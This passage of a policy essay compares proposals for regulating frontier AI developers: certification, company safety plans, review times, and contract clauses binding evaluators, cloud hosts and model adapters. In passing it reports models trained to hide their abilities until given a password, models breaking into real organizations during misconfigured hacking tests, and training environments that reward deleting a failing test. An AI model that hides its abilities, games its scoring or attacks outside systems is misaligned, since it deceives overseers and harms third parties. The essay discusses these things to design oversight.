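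Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the strongest provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. A regulator could therefore require three times the median score using only provisions that companies had already written. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who audits them. The strongest provisions together scored 75% there, against a median of 20%. For analysing and evaluating risks, they scored only 39%.

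This suggests that a regulator could set strict governance requirements immediately. It does not need better science to require a company to name the executive who decides whether to halt a release. It should be more careful about prescribing particular tests, because doing so could lock immature methods into law.

### A certificate for each model

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts aircraft certification to AI. A new regulator, which Salvador calls the Federal AI Administration, would oversee every model that a developer planned to train with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The process would work as follows:

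1. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its security measures, and predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training.
2. The regulator compares those predictions with test results as training proceeds. If the model is far more capable than expected, the developer may have to strengthen its security, and the regulator can pause the training.
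3. While training continues, the two sides write a certification basis and a certification plan, as for an aircraft. The regulator is mainly responsible for the requirements in the basis and the developer for the tests in the plan.
4. The developer runs the tests after training. The regulator repeats some of them and may keep its choice secret.
5. If the results are good enough, the regulator approves the model for specified uses and sets conditions for later testing, inspections and incident reports.

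Writing the documents during training is the best feature of this scheme. Training takes months anyway, so the regulator can comment on the proposed tests without adding much delay. The developer also learns what counts as passing before it sees the results, which makes it harder for either side to change the standard afterwards.

Keeping the choice of tests secret guards against cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer could similarly submit one model for approval and release another. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Salvador considers secret or substituted releases one of the hardest enforcement problems, especially when the developer uses the model only inside the company, and recommends protecting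 employees who report such releases.

The certification basis is harder to write for a model than for an aircraft. The FAA can require emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes, but nobody has a comparable list of results that would show a model is safe. Salvador acknowledges this and suggests relying more on broad principles at first, then adding exact requirements as the regulator gains experience. That reduces the risk of writing bad tests into law, but it also gives officials more discretion and makes violations harder to prove, which is the problem with the current frameworks.

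The regulator would need people who could use that discretion well. The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, according to figures that Salvador cites. Fees from developers could help pay for experts. The US Food and Drug Administration gets slightly more than half of its budget for medical product safety from industry fees. But fees wouldn't solve the problem if government pay rules prevented the agency from matching developers' salaries. Without enough experts, approvals could become as superficial as those for oil spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico.

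### Minimum standards for each company

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a different design, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would apply to companies that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least $10^{26}$ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems.

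For each risk, the company would have to explain how it tests its models and why those tests are sufficient. It would also specify which results require it to act and when it would notify the government. The regulator would set minimum standards for these plans and revise them regularly.

Government examiners would check both whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework met the standards. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help check compliance, but would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives private verifiers the main role in judging adequacy. OpenAI's proposed federal framework also relies on an evaluator, but Khan points out that this evaluator could not block a release.

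Salvador doubted that a healthy market for private regulators could develop, since a few developers starting a few projects a year would provide little business. ARI's blueprint would still work without such a market. If one did develop, developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. These rules should make a verifier less afraid of losing a customer.

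ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory to find enough examiners. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to help governments decide whether to evaluate advanced AI themselves, support private auditors or do both. ARI would have the government do both, but keep enough staff to repeat the private verifiers' work.

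ARI does not provide for comments on drafts or for approval before a framework takes effect. Its closest equivalent to approval is a rule that a developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safety measure is in dispute. The rule could be powerful, but ARI does not specify who may declare a dispute or how serious it must be. Adding an approval step would be fairly easy, because the examiners would already have to judge each framework. They would only need to do it before the company began relying on the text.

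ARI's standards could become stricter but could never allow a lower margin of safety. Officials could relax a technical requirement if better science made that safe, but nobody can measure the margin precisely, so a cautious official would probably keep an outdated test. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This gives some protection against outdated tests, but AI can change a lot in that time.

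The blueprint also claims that the Trump administration was already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, some developers already need something like approval, without knowing in advance what they must do to get it. A written plan would then add to their duties but also make it clearer what approval requires.

### Why a company plan suits the pace of releases

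*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a statute should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Its main objection to regulating models is that the amount of computing used in training has become a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Models like it also perform better when they have more time to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing.

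The threshold is also hard to define. Developers restart failed training runs, and they use existing models to produce data for new ones. A statute would have to specify whether the computing used for each counts, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest choosing which companies to cover by something like their annual spending on AI research. A company-wide law can also deal with dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system.

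They take no position on what a covered company should have to do, so their argument supports a plan for each company but not regulator approval in particular. A spending threshold has weaknesses of its own. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by $10^{26}$ operations in 2024 would fall from over $150 million that year to $1 million by 2028. A law aimed at large budgets would not cover a small company with such a model. Regulators would also have to adjust either kind of threshold often.

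Review times are another reason to approve companies. Salvador assumed that a developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years. By 2026 large developers were releasing new models months apart, and sometimes weeks apart. The table shows how many models a developer would release during reviews of different lengths if it released one every three months.

| Review | Time | New models in that time |
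|---|---|---|
| Change to approved train control software | 45 days | Fewer than 1 |
| Worker safety plan at a Department of Energy site | 90 days | 1 |
| Safety plan for a train control system | 180-day target | 2 |
| New drug | 11-month median in 2022 | 3 or 4 |
| British reactor design | Two-year target | 8 |

A release schedule is a business decision, and a statute can make a company delay a release. But a regulator running several full reviews at once for each developer would probably do them badly. Even the drug review, which took a median of 32.5 months in 1980, is now much faster. Salvador also worries that the United States could lose its lead over China because of delays, and considers this one of the most serious unsolved problems with approval.

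The regulator could instead spend several months on a company's plan and then review only a short supplement for each new model, with the test results and any departures from the plan. A model that crossed a danger threshold in the plan would need separate approval. The 45 days allowed for train software seems a reasonable starting point for that approval. Other models could go ahead once the developer had notified the regulator. The threshold would have to depend on what a model can do, because otherwise a developer could avoid review by calling a major new model a minor update.

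Approval could still favour established companies, because delay may hurt newcomers more than the paperwork. A newcomer that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford to write a plan, but it may have nothing to sell while it waits for a decision. An established competitor can keep selling its approved models. Salvador thinks that subsidies would largely remove the burden on newcomers, which therefore seems too optimistic. The regulator could reduce newcomers' disadvantage by offering first-time applicants early meetings and reviewing their plans first.

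### One plan from draft to approval

Suppose Congress requires each large developer to have an approved company plan before it trains its next frontier model. One developer sells only to private customers, takes no public money and rents its computing from a cloud company. It sends the regulator a draft that resembles many of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. The wording and numbers in this example are invented.

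| Developer's draft | Regulator's comment | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| We will test hacking ability as appropriate. | Who will run the tests, and on which version of the model? | An outside evaluator will test a version without safeguards before anyone uses the model outside the research team. |
| We may consider a pause if risks are severe. | Which result requires a pause, and who orders it? | If the model completes 5 of the 20 test attacks, the chief safety officer must halt its release until the regulator approves further safeguards. |
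| We protect our model weights with strong security. | This does not cover the cloud company's staff. | No single employee of either company can copy the weights. |
| We expect high standards from our suppliers. | Which duties will each supplier accept? | Annexes A to D list duties for evaluators, cloud hosts, suppliers of training environments and firms that adapt the model. |

The regulator has 45 days to comment. It first asks the developer to bar all employees from using the model until the outside tests are complete. The developer replies that its researchers need to use the model to find faults, and the regulator agrees to let a named research team use it on an isolated system. The developer returns the revised plan with a written answer to each comment.

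The regulator then has 90 days to approve or reject the plan. If it needs longer, it must explain why and set a new date, and the developer may not start training in the meantime. The developer may propose a different test if it can show that the test would be at least as informative. This matters because it may be unclear whether 5 successful attacks out of 20 is the right limit, and the developer's engineers may have a better idea.

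Once the regulator approves the plan, breaking it violates the statute, and no purchase contract is involved. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend the approval, which would stop the developer from training its next model. The developer remains responsible for hazards the regulator missed.

Some of the plan has to stay secret. A detailed account of how the developer protects its weights would help a thief, and a description of its training methods would help competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. It proposes outside auditors with deep but secure access. The regulator could similarly read the most sensitive sections at the developer's offices and publish the rest. That would reduce the number of copies of the sensitive sections, but the public would have to trust the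 regulator's judgement of them.

### The outside evaluator

The developer now has to bind its contractors to the plan. Evaluators are an obvious place to start, because they may receive a powerful model with its safeguards turned off. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. A hacking test gives the model a target to attack, and if an engineer leaves the wrong connection open, the model may attack a real company.

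The developer's approved plan cannot prevent this if the evaluator has never agreed to follow it. Their contract also has to settle who checks the test system, since each company may otherwise assume that the other has done so. A suitable clause might read:

> The Evaluator shall carry out the duties in Annex A of the Safety Plan that the Regulator approved on 1 March 2028, and in any later approved version that the Developer sends to the Evaluator. The Evaluator shall not begin a test until a named employee of each party has confirmed in writing that the test system cannot reach any outside network. If the model reaches an outside network, the Evaluator shall stop the test immediately and notify the Developer and the Regulator within 24 hours.

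The developer could enforce this clause by withholding payment, ending the contract or suing for its losses. The regulator ordinarily could not sue on the contract, although it could penalize the developer for breaching the plan. An organization that the model attacked would not be a party to the contract either, so it would probably have to sue for negligence.

An evaluator that reports an accident may embarrass its paying customer. The statute should therefore also require evaluators to report accidents to the regulator, as US law requires suppliers of nuclear components to report dangerous defects.

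### The cloud host

A cloud company may store the model weights and run the machines that train the model. Salvador would have the regulator certify data centres for different levels of security, so that a developer could train its most valuable models only in the best protected ones. Cloud companies would also verify their customers' identities, so that a developer couldn't avoid attention by training half of a model under one order and half under another. Salvador relied partly on a reporting rule for large data centres in a 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025, so the new statute would need its own rule.

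The host may hire other companies to repair machines or guard buildings. Its contract with the developer therefore needs a flow-down clause:

> The Host shall maintain the security measures in Annex B of the approved Safety Plan wherever it stores or runs the Developer's model weights. Before a subcontractor gains access to the weights, or to machines that hold them, the Host shall obtain the subcontractor's written agreement to maintain the same measures and to require them of its own subcontractors.

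The developer could enforce the clause against the host, and the host could enforce the matching terms against the repair company. The developer ordinarily could not sue the repair company for breach of contract. If the host needed a certificate, the regulator could act against the host directly, as the FAA can with aircraft repair stations.

A small developer may be unable to persuade a huge cloud company to change its standard contract. Congress could solve this by requiring the clause, as the law already does for companies that handle American patients' records. The cloud company would then have to accept the clause from every developer the statute covered.

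### Training environments and adapted models

Developers also buy training environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives a score. An environment might imitate an office computer system or contain a faulty program for the model to repair. If it gives full marks to a model that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program, the model may learn to cheat.

Annex C of the plan could require the supplier to check its scoring, keep records of changes and report faults promptly. The developer would enforce these duties through the purchase contract. But the same supplier may sell the environment to several developers, and one developer has little reason to warn the others. A legal duty on the supplier to warn every customer, like the one on suppliers of train control software, would fit this situation better.

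Some customers adapt the finished model. A software company might train it further on legal documents and sell the result to law firms. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even by accident. If a developer makes such a change during Salvador's certification process, it has to repeat a large sample of the tests. A customer that makes the same change should have similar duties, which the developer can put into its licence:

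> The Customer shall maintain the safeguards in Annex D of the approved Safety Plan and shall pass the tests in that Annex before supplying an adapted model to anyone else. The Customer shall include this clause in every contract under which it supplies the adapted model. The parties intend that the Regulator may enforce this clause directly, and neither party may waive it without the Regulator's written consent.

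The developer could enforce this clause quickly by cutting off the customer's access. The regulator would also have a good argument that it could sue, because the parties have named it and stated their intention. The clinics in *Astra* had no such term. The statute should still confirm the regulator's right, since that right would otherwise depend on how a court applied a particular state's contract law.

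These duties could be too heavy for a small firm that only wants the model to write in its house style. The developer could run the tests automatically on its own service and charge the firm for them. The regulator could also exempt minor changes, provided it had evidence that these changes left the safeguards intact.

### When the model weights are public

Flow-down works for hosted models because the developer controls access. Some developers instead publish their model weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. They can still attach a licence with the same clause, but they may not know who has the model. Someone can pass on a copy without the licence, and a person who plans to build a weapon will not care about breaching a contract.

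A developer that publishes its model's weights also loses its quickest remedy, since it cannot cut off access to a copy on someone else's computer. ARI would let the government order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from service, which would work for a hosted model but not for published weights.

A regulator could still bind large companies that host or adapt a public model, because they are easy to find and have something to lose. The statute would have to impose duties on them directly, since they may have no dealings with the developer. It would have much less effect on individuals and on companies abroad.

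Publishing the weights should therefore require separate approval, even if the regulator has already approved the model as a hosted service. Salvador recommends testing a model under the conditions its users will have. For public weights, that means letting evaluators retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then measuring what it can do. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can keep the model on its own service, where the contracts still work.
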